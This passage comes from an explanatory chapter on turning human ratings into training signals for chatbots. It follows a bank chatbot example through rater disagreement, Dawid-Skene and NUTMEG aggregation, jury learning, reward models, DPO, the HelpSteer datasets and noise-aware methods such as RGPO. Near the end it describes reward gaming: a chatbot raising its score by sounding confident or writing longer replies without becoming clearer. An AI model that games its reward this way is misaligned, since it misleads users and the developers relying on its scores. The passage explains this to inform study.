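If age made no difference, the four objections would come from exactly these four people once in 210 cases. Age is therefore a plausible explanation if the bank decided, before it saw the answers, to compare age groups. If it also compared raters by gender, region, income and education on hundreds of evenly split replies, it would find some neat patterns by chance.

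### Four causes of disagreement

Kraus and Kroll classify disagreement as noise if it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or error, and as signal if it comes from the beliefs and experience that raters have to draw on. They would fix the noise and record the signal. Ambiguous texts need a category of their own, because careful raters with the same values can still read them differently.

| Cause | What points to it | Remedy |
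|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater answers implausibly fast or fails attention checks | Remove the ratings or give them less weight |
| An unclear question | Raters judged different things, such as tone and accuracy | Rewrite the question and ask again |
| An ambiguous text | Raters understood the text differently | Record that the answer is uncertain |
| Different values or experience | Raters understood the text alike but judged it differently | Make sure each group takes part, and report its ratings |

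Ratings alone rarely show why raters disagree, and disagreements in one dataset can have several causes. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026), a study of how readers interpret the link between two passages, attributes the variation partly to differences in interpretation and partly to error.

Asking raters for their reasons helps separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection called VariErr, for which four people judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. They explained each label, and later all four judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, was valid. A label is probably a mistake if the rater who gave it later rejects their own explanation. Other disagreements are more likely to remain after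 this check. For example, two of the four thought that "yeah i can believe that" implies "I agree with what you said", while the other two thought it left the matter open, and both readings are defensible.

In the bank's case, the four older raters might write that the reply treats them as incompetent, which would suggest that the disagreement comes from their experience. If they instead wrote that the reply doesn't explain how to set up the app, while the other six had judged only its politeness, the bank should rewrite its question.

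### What each summary keeps

Suppose the ten people also score the reply from 1 to 7. The younger raters give it 6, 6, 5, 6, 5 and 6, and the older ones 2, 1, 2 and 2.

| Summary | Result | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Acceptable | The more common answer | That anyone objected |
| Mean | 4.1 | The balance of all the scores | That nobody gave a score near 4 |
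| Distribution | 60% yes, 40% no | The size of the minority | Who objected |
| Report by group | Under 50: 6 of 6 accept; over 70: 0 of 4 accept | Who objected | Differences within each group, if it gives only averages |

Reporting ratings by group also lets the bank adjust for who reads the reply. If 80 per cent of the customers who get this reply are over 70, and the ten raters are typical of their age groups, only 20 per cent of those customers would accept it. But four raters over 70 are too few to establish what older customers think. Even if a quarter of all customers over 70 accepted the reply, four chosen at random would all object about a third of the time.

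*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) describes a conversation in which a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promised to be there when the user came back. Of 104 American raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and 8 were unsure. Among the 23 Black raters, 70 per cent called it unsafe, compared with 36 per cent of the 25 White raters, so a panel of only the White raters would not have produced a majority for "unsafe". The researchers chose this conversation to illustrate a difference, so it doesn't show how large such gaps usually are.

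The conversation comes from DICES, a dataset that Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues built to study how people differ in their views of chatbot safety (*DICES Dataset*, 2023). Its smaller part contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for equal numbers from each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Each person rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety questions, so differences between groups can't come from one group having seen worse conversations. A "yes" to any question about harm, bias, misinformation, politics or policy violations counted as a rating of "unsafe".

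Before analysing the ratings, the researchers removed 19 people who seemed careless, for example because they rushed or gave every conversation the same label. According to Homan and colleagues, raters also came under suspicion if they disagreed with others unusually often, but someone then checked each suspect's answers by hand. Removing people automatically for disagreeing would have undermined a dataset about disagreement. The researchers removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, which changed the panel's gender balance. The men may have been more careless, but whoever collects the ratings should report such a shift.

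Aroyo and colleagues found that some demographic characteristics mattered more than others, and they acknowledge that sincere differences are still hard to separate from error. Homan and colleagues analysed these conversations and 990 others and found that combinations of characteristics, such as ethnicity and gender, also mattered. Some of these groups are very small. Their finding that Indigenous raters were particularly sensitive to harmful conversations is based on ten people.

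### The Dawid-Skene model

Raters sometimes disagree on questions that have a right answer, such as whether a reply states the interest rate after the sixth month. If the bank can't check every reply itself, it can estimate the right answers with the Dawid-Skene model, which Learning Commons used for its ratings of school texts. Dawid and Skene proposed the model in 1979 to estimate patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

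The model describes each rater by error rates, such as how often the rater says "yes" when the right answer is "no". At the start, nobody knows the error rates or the right answers, so a program estimates them in turn:

1. It takes the majority vote on each reply as a first guess.
2. It estimates each rater's error rates by comparing the rater's answers with the current guesses.
3. It recalculates the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to raters who make fewer errors.
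4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose the program currently estimates that half of all replies state the rate, that raters A and B are right 70 per cent of the time, and that C is right 95 per cent of the time. For one reply, A and B say "yes" and C says "no". In step 3, the program multiplies the share of replies with each true answer by the chance that the raters would respond as they did:

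- If the true answer is "yes": 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.012
- If the true answer is "no": 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.043
- Probability of "no" = 0.043 / (0.012 + 0.043) = 0.78

C therefore outweighs A and B. When the program returns to step 2, it counts this reply as 0.78 of a "no" and 0.22 of a "yes". To update A's rate of wrongly saying "yes", it adds up the "no" probabilities for the replies where A said "yes", then divides by the sum of the "no" probabilities for all replies.

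The model assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If most of them overlook the same omission, as they did with the loan reply, it will output their shared mistake as the true answer. It also assumes that all replies with the same true answer are equally hard to judge. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, in which the chance of a correct answer is 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)). α is the rater's ability and β is how easy the reply is to judge. A rater with an ability of 1 would be right 88 per cent of the time on a reply with β = 2, and 55 per cent of the time on one with β = 0.2.

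### When there is no single true answer

The Dawid-Skene model assumes that each question has one true answer, even if the question is whether a remark about older people is acceptable. Suppose six of ten raters answer "yes" and four answer "no", and the model starts by assuming that both answers are equally common and that every rater is right 80 per cent of the time. The two extra "yes" answers give odds of (0.8/0.2)² = 16 to 1, so a 60:40 split among people becomes a 94 per cent probability that the remark is "truly" acceptable. If the older raters object to many similar remarks, the model will also estimate that they make many errors and give their answers less weight.

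*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) simulated this problem with 150 artificial raters, 80 per cent in a majority group and 20 per cent in a minority. Each of 500 items received five ratings. On some items the two groups held opposite opinions, and some ratings were random. Majority vote, Dawid-Skene and three related methods recovered the majority's opinion well, but they recovered the minority's opinion less often as the share of divisive items rose.

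The NUTMEG model estimates how reliable each rater is but allows the true answer to differ between groups. In a simulation, it recovered most of the minority's opinions without losing much accuracy for the majority. It also judged raters more fairly, with reliability estimates that correlated with the true values at 0.81, against 0.58 for MACE, a close relative of Dawid-Skene. But the simulation favours NUTMEG, because every careful rater in it shares their group's opinion, whereas members of real groups disagree with each other.

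Smaller groups also need more ratings per item. When the minority made up 30 per cent of raters, NUTMEG estimated its opinions with 92 per cent accuracy from five ratings per item. When the minority made up 10 per cent, more than 15 would have been necessary. If raters are assigned at random, about a fifth of items with 15 ratings will have none from a 10 per cent minority (0.9¹⁵ = 0.21). The bank would do better to assign a few older raters to every reply that concerns older people.

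On real ratings of politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's group labels predicted new raters' answers better than classifiers trained on majority votes or individual ratings. On ratings of offensiveness, the method made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues suggest that this is because demographic groups did not differ systematically in what they found offensive. For example, some raters found encouragement offensive if it contained swearing, but this didn't depend on their background.

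### Training on the distribution

A developer can also train a model on the split itself. With a majority label, the training target for the reply about the app is 100 per cent "acceptable". With a *soft label*, the target is 60 per cent "acceptable" and 40 per cent "unacceptable". If the model predicts a probability *p* for "acceptable", a common measure of its error is:

error = −0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

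The error is lowest at p = 0.6, where it is 0.67, compared with 0.98 at p = 0.9. The training therefore pushes the model towards the actual split rather than certainty. In research on links between passages, *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* reports that training on distributions has consistently worked better than training on majority labels.

The accuracy of a soft label depends on the sample of raters. If six of ten raters accept a text, the acceptance rate among customers could be anywhere from roughly 30 to 90 per cent. Random answers also count as opinions in a soft label, so the bank still has to remove careless raters. Nor does the share of raters who object show which customers would.

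### Predicting each rater

Some models predict how each rater would judge a text. This makes sense if raters differ in stable ways, and *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) found signs of this in the VariErr dataset. Its four raters differed in how often they used each label and in which other raters they tended to agree with.

Leonardelli and colleagues organised the 2025 edition of Learning with Disagreements, a public contest for models of rater disagreement. Fifteen teams predicted the distribution of ratings for each text, the rating each person gave, or both. The table compares the best predictions of individual ratings with a baseline that always predicts the most common rating.

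| What people judged | Raters | Best system's error | Baseline error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, from 1 to 6 | 872 | 15.6% of the scale | 23.9% of the scale |
| Irony, yes or no, in nine languages | 506 | 28.9% of ratings | 31.6% of ratings |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 8.0% of the scale | 36.2% of the scale |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 4 | 12.4% of label decisions | 34.5% of label decisions |

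The best systems did well when only four people had rated all the texts and the systems could use their written explanations. With 506 raters and no explanations, the winner barely improved on the baseline. Predicting the distribution of answers was also difficult. For a yes/no question such as irony, the best system's predicted share of "yes" answers was off by about 21 percentage points on average, against 26 for the baseline. The recorded shares were rough because each text had only about five ratings, so a system could have matched them perfectly only by luck.

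The overall winner gave a language model as many of one rater's earlier ratings as would fit in its prompt and asked it to predict that person's next rating. These examples improved the predictions considerably, while age, gender and other demographic details added almost nothing. Nationality and ethnicity did help another team, which trained a smaller model. A bank that wants to predict a customer's reaction may therefore learn more from a few of that customer's past ratings than from the customer's age. However, all the raters in the test had also appeared in the training data, so the contest didn't show how well the systems would predict new customers' reactions.

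### Jury learning

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, use predictions of individual ratings to let developers choose whose judgments count. They trained their system on 107,620 social media comments, each with toxicity scores from five of 17,280 raters, together with details of the raters' backgrounds. It works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict each rater's score for a new comment from the text, the rater's earlier scores and the groups the rater belongs to.
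2. The developer specifies a jury, such as twelve people of whom six are women and three are Black.
3. The system draws many juries that fit this description from the raters in the dataset.
4. It predicts every juror's score, averages the scores within each jury and takes the median of these averages as the verdict.
5. It shows how much the verdict varied between juries and how individual jurors probably voted.

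If older and younger raters judged as they did in the bank's example, a jury with two members over 70 would accept the reply about the app by ten votes to two. A jury with eight members over 70 would reject the reply by eight votes to four. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse a verdict. This helps developers notice contested decisions, but it could also help them pick a jury that gives the result they want.

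Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries. These juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White people as the dataset's default mix of raters would have, and they changed the classification of 14 per cent of comments. This shows that the choice of jury matters in practice, but not that the new verdicts were better. The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined scores. Adding simulated jurors will not help if the model mispredicts how older people in general feel about a remark.

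### Disagreement that the options hide

People can express a preference only between the replies they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If both candidate replies are secular, users' choices between them will not reveal this difference.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. In every country, people's choices varied widely between traditional and secular values, and between security and self-expression. The 21 language models the researchers tested leaned towards secular, self-expressive replies in English, and only 41 per cent of people's preference scores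 fell in the same region. The researchers had selected three of the four replies to express different values, so people may differ less in ordinary use.

Four replies sampled from the same model varied little, and included a traditional reply only 15 per cent of the time. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, this rose to 60 per cent. They also tried to train models towards particular values. Models trained on ordinary replies did little better than the originals, while those trained on the varied replies won about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. But an AI judge both chose the preferred replies for training and compared the results, so this experiment does not show that the models learned real people's preferences.

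Zhang and colleagues then used varied replies to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people compared the same replies to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can study how their choices differ, whereas only one person rated each reply in PRISM. Raters also explained their choice in 44 per cent of the comparisons.

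### One rulebook or many views?

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that people collecting ratings should decide in advance whether they want raters to apply one standard or give their own opinions. They gave 60 people the same 200 Twitter posts, and each person received one of three sets of instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
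|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines on hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Giving raters the short definition did not make them agree more. They seem to have relied on their own opinions instead, so someone who collects ratings this way may wrongly think that the raters are applying a common standard. The detailed guidelines did increase agreement, but raters can agree on a rule that is wrong.

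A company has good reasons to use trained experts and a rulebook. Customers can expect it to treat similar cases alike, and critics can read a published rule and object to it. When two trained raters disagree, the company can find out whether one made a mistake or the rule has a gap. Experts may also recognise risks that most people miss. In DICES, a safety expert labelled each conversation and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority in 34 per cent of conversations. In 30 per cent of all conversations, only the experts judged the conversation unsafe, and in 4 per cent only the crowd did. If the experts were right, a majority vote would have let many harmful replies through. But these experts also write the company's rating guidelines, so some of the difference may reflect a stricter policy rather than better judgment.

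Writing and using the rulebook can take a lot of work. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's leaked guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages. Raters need training and time to look things up, and no rulebook covers every case. Whoever writes the rulebook decides which view prevails. If nobody over 70 helped write the bank's rulebook, it might permit the remark about the app, and the trained raters would then all approve it.

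If the bank keeps every individual rating, it can see that a rule is controversial before adopting it. It can also calculate a majority vote, a mean or a group report from the ratings at any time, and combine them differently if its customers or its policy change. If it keeps only the majority label, it can't recover the individual ratings.

But this approach needs far more ratings. Röttger and colleagues estimate that representing a population's views on a single text takes dozens or even hundreds of people. At the earlier rate of £1,350 for 10,000 ratings, 100 opinions on each of 2,000 replies would cost £27,000. Using two trained raters per reply would require only 4,000 ratings, though each would cost more. The bank would also have to store personal information about its raters, and it could no longer use low agreement to detect careless work. It would still have to decide what the chatbot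 may say, because collecting more opinions doesn't settle which ones to follow.

The bank can combine the two approaches by collecting many opinions on a small, varied set of replies, using the disagreements to write its rules, and having trained raters apply the rules to the rest. For the reply about the app, the rule might be not to assume that customers lack a skill because of their age. The chatbot could then explain how to set up the app and offer every customer the same help, which the younger raters would probably accept too. Other conflicts have no such solution. If some customers want the chatbot to warn them against a risky loan and others find the warning patronising, the bank must choose a default or let customers choose.

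## How do ratings become a training signal?

Suppose the bank has collected scores for 2,000 replies and several thousand choices between pairs of replies. Its chatbot will write many more replies that no rater sees, so the bank trains a reward model to predict how people would rate a new reply. It then uses those predictions to train the chatbot.

### Two ways to train a reward model

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. Developers add a final layer that turns the model's internal representation of a request and a reply into a number, or several numbers if raters judged several properties. These numbers are meaningless until the model is trained. During training, a program compares them with the ratings, calculates an error called the *loss*, adjusts the model slightly to reduce it, and repeats this for thousands of replies.

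If raters scored a named property, the usual loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − raters' score)²

The bank's five raters gave the loan reply an average of 6.0 for clarity. With squared error as the loss, a prediction of 4 would have a loss of 4, and a prediction of 5.5 would have a loss of 0.25.

If raters compared replies, there is no score to predict. Developers then use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing one reply over another depends on the gap between their scores. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and the loss is low if the scores make the raters' choices probable:

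loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

| r(chosen) − r(rejected) | Predicted chance of the raters' choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Because only the gap matters, a reply about mortgages that scores 4 is not necessarily better than a reply about loans that scores 2.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two losses on the same replies. Raters working for the chip company Nvidia scored each of two replies from 0 to 4 on five properties, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. The researchers tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs of replies in which the model should score the better one higher.

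| Training method | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Squared error, five properties | 92.4 |
| Squared error, helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Paired loss | 91.5 |
| Paired loss, multiplied by 1, 2 or 3 for the strength of the preference | 92.7 |
| Squared error on helpfulness, then the multiplied paired loss | 93.7 |

The two losses did about equally well once the paired loss took the strength of the preference into account. Using one after the other worked best, probably because scores and choices contain different information. When two replies had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 per cent of cases.

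### Three uses of the scores

The bank can use the reward model to filter training data. It could score 100,000 old replies and continue training its chatbot only on those with a predicted clarity above 5. The cutoff requires scores with a fixed meaning, which a model trained on squared error provides. Scores from Wang and colleagues' best paired model ranged from −33.5 to 2.7 on RewardBench, and no score in that range corresponds to "clear enough". With a paired model, the bank could only keep the best of several replies to the same question.

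The bank can also have the chatbot write ten replies to each question and show the customer the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the chatbot, so the bank can drop the method at any time, but it has to pay for ten replies to deliver one.

*Reinforcement learning* uses the reward model's scores to adjust the chatbot. In the version that worked best for Wang and colleagues, the chatbot writes four replies to a request, and the program subtracts the average score of the other three from each reply's score. If the scores are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the differences are −2.7, −1.3, 0 and +4. The program then makes replies with positive differences more probable and those with negative differences less so. A penalty limits how far the chatbot moves from the original, because the reward model's predictions become unreliable for texts unlike those the raters saw.

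This training raised a Llama 3.1 model's score on Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 55.7 to 85.0, and made its replies about 27 per cent longer on another test. A different reinforcement learning algorithm with the same reward model reached only 58.6, so the outcome depends on much more than the ratings. An AI judge scored Arena Hard, and people might have rated the new replies lower.

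*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the chatbot directly on the raters' choices, without a reward model. It uses the paired loss, but replaces each reply's score with β × ln(p/p₀), where p₀ is the original chatbot's probability of writing that reply and p is the current chatbot's. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen reply and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 0.1, the gap between their scores is 0.1 × (ln 2 − ln 0.5) = 0.14, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.63. With a larger β, a smaller change to the chatbot gives the same loss. DPO is simpler to run, but the chatbot learns only from the replies in the dataset, not from new ones it writes. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, all three versions of DPO did worse than both kinds of reinforcement learning.

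### Rating properties separately

Raters who give an overall preference each decide how much clarity matters compared with honesty, but if they rate named properties separately, the developer has to decide. In an early example of separate ratings, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained LaMDA, a Google chatbot, on judgments of whether a reply was sensible, specific, interesting and safe.

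Five crowd workers judged the quality of each reply. A reply counted as sensible if at least three said "yes", and the same rule applied to the other two qualities. Raters who found that a reply made no sense did not judge whether it was specific. The quality ratings covered 6,400 conversations, with 121,000 turns according to the paper's text and 61,000 according to its summary table. Three people judged the safety of each reply in another 8,000 conversations, some of which crowd workers had deliberately steered towards sensitive topics or harmful answers.

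Asking separate questions about sensibleness and specificity made it harder to get good ratings with generic answers. An earlier program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70 per cent for sensibleness, more than some large chatbots. It would have done badly on specificity, because its answers fit any conversation.

LaMDA learned to predict the ratings of its own replies. It discarded candidate replies whose predicted safety was too low, ranked the rest by quality and sent the best one. The developers also used the predictions to select 800,000 good turns of dialogue from 2.5 million for further training. Raters found 92.3 per cent of the finished chatbot's replies sensible. Thoppilan and colleagues estimate that without the ratings, a model might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to do as well. Making the model larger hardly improved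 safety until they also trained it on safety ratings.

The developers of Sparrow, a chatbot from Google's sister company DeepMind, broke the goal of good behaviour into detailed rules and asked raters about one rule at a time. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that Sparrow broke the rules in 8 per cent of cases when people tried to make it do so. On factual questions, it cited evidence correctly 78 per cent of the time. For the bank, one such rule might be "If you mention an introductory rate, state the rate that follows." A rater asked about that rule has to look for the later rate, which a rater choosing the better of two replies may never think to do.

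### Who sets the weights?

A program that ranks replies needs a single number, so developers have to combine the property scores. LaMDA ranked its safe replies by this sum, where P is the predicted chance that raters would say "yes":

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

A dull but sensible reply might have a 0.95 chance of being sensible, 0.5 of being specific and 0.2 of being interesting, while a livelier reply has chances of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6. LaMDA's weights, which count sensibleness three times, put the dull reply slightly ahead, at 3.55 to 3.50. With equal weights, the livelier reply would win by 2.1 to 1.65. The developers chose the weights because they worked well on all of their measures, and the raters had no say in them.

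The bank faces the same choice. Suppose raters give the short loan reply 6 for clarity and 2 for disclosure, and give a version that states the later rate 5 for clarity and 6 for disclosure. In a weighted average, the short reply scores higher only if clarity gets more than 80 per cent of the weight. The bank could also treat disclosure as LaMDA treated safety and first discard every reply that scores below 4 on it, so that clarity could not make up for the missing rate.

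### The HelpSteer datasets

Raters for Nvidia's public HelpSteer datasets first scored separate properties of each reply and later gave overall preferences between replies. In the first dataset, *HelpSteer* (2023), they scored helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4. The guidelines described each score. A 2 for helpfulness, for example, meant that a reply was partly helpful but missed the overall goal in some way. *ORBIT* (2026), which uses the dataset to test a way of controlling several properties at once, gives its size as 37,120 replies. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) kept the five properties but recruited more raters and had at least three score each reply. The same raters supplied the preferences described above. For the latest dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters only which reply was better,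 by how much and why.

| Dataset | Raters | Size | Agreement after cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 200 | 37,120 replies | Unknown, as each reply had one rater |
| HelpSteer2, property scores | About 1,000 | 21,362 replies | 0.43 to 0.79 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences | The same | 7,118 pairs | 0.88 |
| HelpSteer3, preferences | Over 6,400 | 40,476 pairs | 0.89 |

The agreement figures are a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The high agreement on preferences comes mostly from cleaning the data. The raw HelpSteer2 preferences had a kappa of 0.49. The researchers then kept only the three most similar judgments of each pair and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely, which raised kappa to 0.84. Removing pairs without a clear winner raised it to 0.88. Both increases came from discarding existing ratings. The cleaned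 data may well be better for training, but the bank can't use the 0.88 figure to predict how well its own raters would agree.

Agreement on the HelpSteer2 scores also differed between properties. It was 0.79 for helpfulness but only 0.43 for coherence. Coherence is the closest of the five properties to clarity, and the guidelines describe it as how lucid, cogent and self-consistent a reply is. The low agreement may be partly because nearly all the replies were coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4, so the scores varied little. Helpfulness and correctness scores correlated at 0.94. Either raters cared about little besides correctness when they judged helpfulness, or they based both scores on one impression. The five scores therefore contain less information than five independent scores would.

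More careful collection seems to have mattered more than the size of the dataset. A Llama 3 model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8 on RewardBench, while the same model trained on the first HelpSteer, which has far more replies, scored 66.1. But HelpSteer2 also contains better and more varied replies, so the improvement can't be due only to the number of raters per reply.

To train chatbots, Wang and colleagues combined three of the scores as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. They chose the weights that best separated good replies from bad ones in RewardBench, so the benchmark's creators indirectly helped to set them. The effect on the chatbots was modest. DPO raised the model's Arena Hard score from 39.6 to 41.8, which is within the margin of error, and improved its result on a test of truthfulness. Reinforcement learning left Arena Hard almost unchanged and made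 the truthfulness result worse.

Separate scores also make it possible to train with SteerLM, a method in which the chatbot learns from replies labelled with their property scores and the developer then requests the scores it should aim for. Wang and colleagues requested 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but 2 for complexity and verbosity. A bank could request shorter replies without collecting new ratings. An overall preference doesn't allow this, because it doesn't record how much length contributed to the choice.

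A reward model trained on overall preferences can also learn to favour longer replies. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English part of HelpSteer3 and another on the part in other languages. When a correct and an incorrect reply were both short, the English model scored the correct one higher 84.6 per cent of the time. When the incorrect reply was longer, this fell to 59.8 per cent. For the multilingual model it fell only from 84.7 to 78.3 per cent. Yet reinforcement learning with the English model raised a Llama 3.3 chatbot's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual model raised it only to 69.8. A reward model's accuracy on a benchmark is thus a poor guide to how good the resulting chatbot will be, at least when an AI judge compares the chatbots.

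It remains unclear whether property scores produce better reward models. Training on helpfulness alone did slightly better on RewardBench than training on all five properties, but RewardBench only tests which reply is better overall. A bank that wants to know why a reply scored badly would learn more from the model with five scores.

### Rating leaks and omissions

In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected ratings for AI agents that write emails and messages on a user's behalf. Such an agent may pass on private details it finds in the user's files. In one example, an aid worker asks for an email listing households that need food rations, and one draft adds the children's medical measurements, which the recipient doesn't need.

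The researchers recruited 599 people through Prolific, who made 3,516 sets of judgments on 1,350 pairs of drafts. For each draft, raters marked whether it leaked sensitive information and whether it omitted something the task required. They also chose the better draft and explained their choice. They saw an AI system's list of the information in each draft only after submitting these answers, which they could then revise. The list didn't say what was private or relevant. This arrangement avoids the problem that Schroeder and colleagues found with AI suggestions, although the list can still influence the revisions.

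| Question | Raters giving the same answer | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Which draft is better? | 78.1% | 0.61 |
| Does this draft leak something? | 78.4% | 0.56 |
| Does this draft omit something? | 75.8% | 0.12 |

Kappa is low for omissions partly because raters marked only 16.5 per cent of drafts as omitting something. They also saw the two drafts but not the files the agent had read, so they could usually notice a missing fact only if the other draft contained it.

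Tamber and colleagues then trained small models by reinforcement learning with two kinds of reward. The first came from a reward model trained to predict preferences and leaks, but not omissions, because raters had marked too few of them. The second came from an AI judge that read the raters' judgments and explanations for the two original drafts before it compared new drafts for the same task. The table shows the results for one model, Nemotron-3-Nano-4B.

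| Reward | Drafts that leak | Drafts that omit | Drafts that do neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Reward model | 27.8% | 62.4% | 26.1% |
| AI judge with the raters' explanations | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |

Both rewards halved the leaks, but the model trained with the first reward also left out more of what users needed. A bank that rewarded its chatbot for clarity and politeness without measuring disclosure could see a similar result. The written explanations seem to have helped because they showed the judge what people considered private or necessary in that case.

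The evidence has several limits. AI models invented all the scenarios. The figures in the table come from two other AI judges, which also read human ratings and might miss the same problems as the judge that supplied the reward. On 60 drafts that the researchers had labelled, such judges agreed with them only moderately about leaks (kappa 0.54) and less about omissions (0.37). The trained models are also small. GPT-5.5, without this training, neither leaked nor omitted anything in 63.2 per cent of its drafts.

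### What noise does to the scores

Ratings contain mistakes, and a reward model learns from those too. Suppose that 90 per cent of customers prefer reply A, which states the later interest rate, to reply B, which doesn't. If every choice reached the bank correctly, the paired loss would lead to a gap of ln(90/10) = 2.20 between the two scores. Now suppose that a random 20 per cent of the choices are recorded the wrong way round. The share of recorded choices in favour of A is then:

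0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The gap shrinks to ln(74/26) = 1.05, but A still comes first. Random errors don't change the order as long as they affect fewer than half of the choices, but they do weaken the training. With the usual penalty set to a strength of 1, ideal reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by exp(gap), which is 9 with clean data and 2.8 with the noisy data.

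Noise can also distort comparisons between topics. If raters of mortgage replies make no mistakes and 75 per cent of them prefer one reply, the gap between the two replies is 1.10. The reward model would treat that preference as slightly stronger than the one for A, although it is much weaker. Noise distorts scores too. If a reply's true average is 6 but a fifth of its ratings are random numbers from 1 to 7, which average 4, the reward model learns to predict 5.6.

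Errors that mostly favour one reply can reverse the order. Suppose 90 per cent of raters would prefer A after a careful reading, but half of them are in a hurry and pick B because it is shorter. The raters who prefer B make no mistakes. Only 45 per cent of the recorded choices then favour A, and the gap is ln(45/55) = −0.20, so the bank would train its chatbot to leave the rate out.

### Giving reliable raters more weight

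Ordinary DPO treats a pair on which raters split three to two exactly like a pair on which all five agreed. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, propose a method called RGPO that takes account of both the split and the people behind it:

1. It uses the Dawid-Skene model to estimate how often each rater is right and which reply in each pair is truly better. It drops pairs that it estimates to be ties.
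2. For each remaining pair, it gives reliable raters more weight and measures how evenly the votes split. The measure, *H*, is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 for an even split.
3. It multiplies the pair's loss by ½ × (1 + tanh((1 − H)/λ)), where the developer chooses λ.

With five equally reliable raters and λ = 1, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if the raters are unanimous and 0.51 if they split three to two, which is still more than half the weight of a unanimous pair.

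Huang and colleagues added RGPO to DPO and two related methods, using two language models and two datasets. Of 36 benchmark results, 32 improved, 15 by a statistically significant amount, and four got slightly worse. With DPO and a Llama 3 model, the Arena Hard score rose from 43.7 to 46.6. Most of this gain came from the first step, since the score was 45.4 without the third step's weights. RGPO helped most where the original method had performed very badly. On HelpSteer2 data, one method had cut the Llama model's Arena Hard score from 36.9 to 6.1. With RGPO, the score was 26.1, still lower than before training.

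The HelpSteer2 results are also hard to interpret, because that dataset doesn't identify its raters. The researchers used each rating's position in the list instead, so "rater 1" is whoever came first for each reply. They point to consistent differences between the positions, but six positions can't have measured the reliability of about 1,000 individuals. The other dataset, MultiPref, identifies its 227 raters, but some judged too few pairs for stable reliability estimates. The researchers trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters, and AI judges scored the results.

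RGPO assumes that each pair has a single true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary, not an objectively correct answer, but the training still uses it as the correct answer. RGPO therefore shares the Dawid-Skene model's tendency to treat a minority of raters with different values as unreliable.

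## What goes wrong when a model is trained on ratings?

A chatbot trained with a reward model improves only as far as the predicted ratings match the property the bank cares about. If the reward model also predicts high ratings for confident or long replies, the chatbot can raise its score by sounding confident or writing more, even if its replies get no clearer.

### Errors of the reward model and errors of the raters

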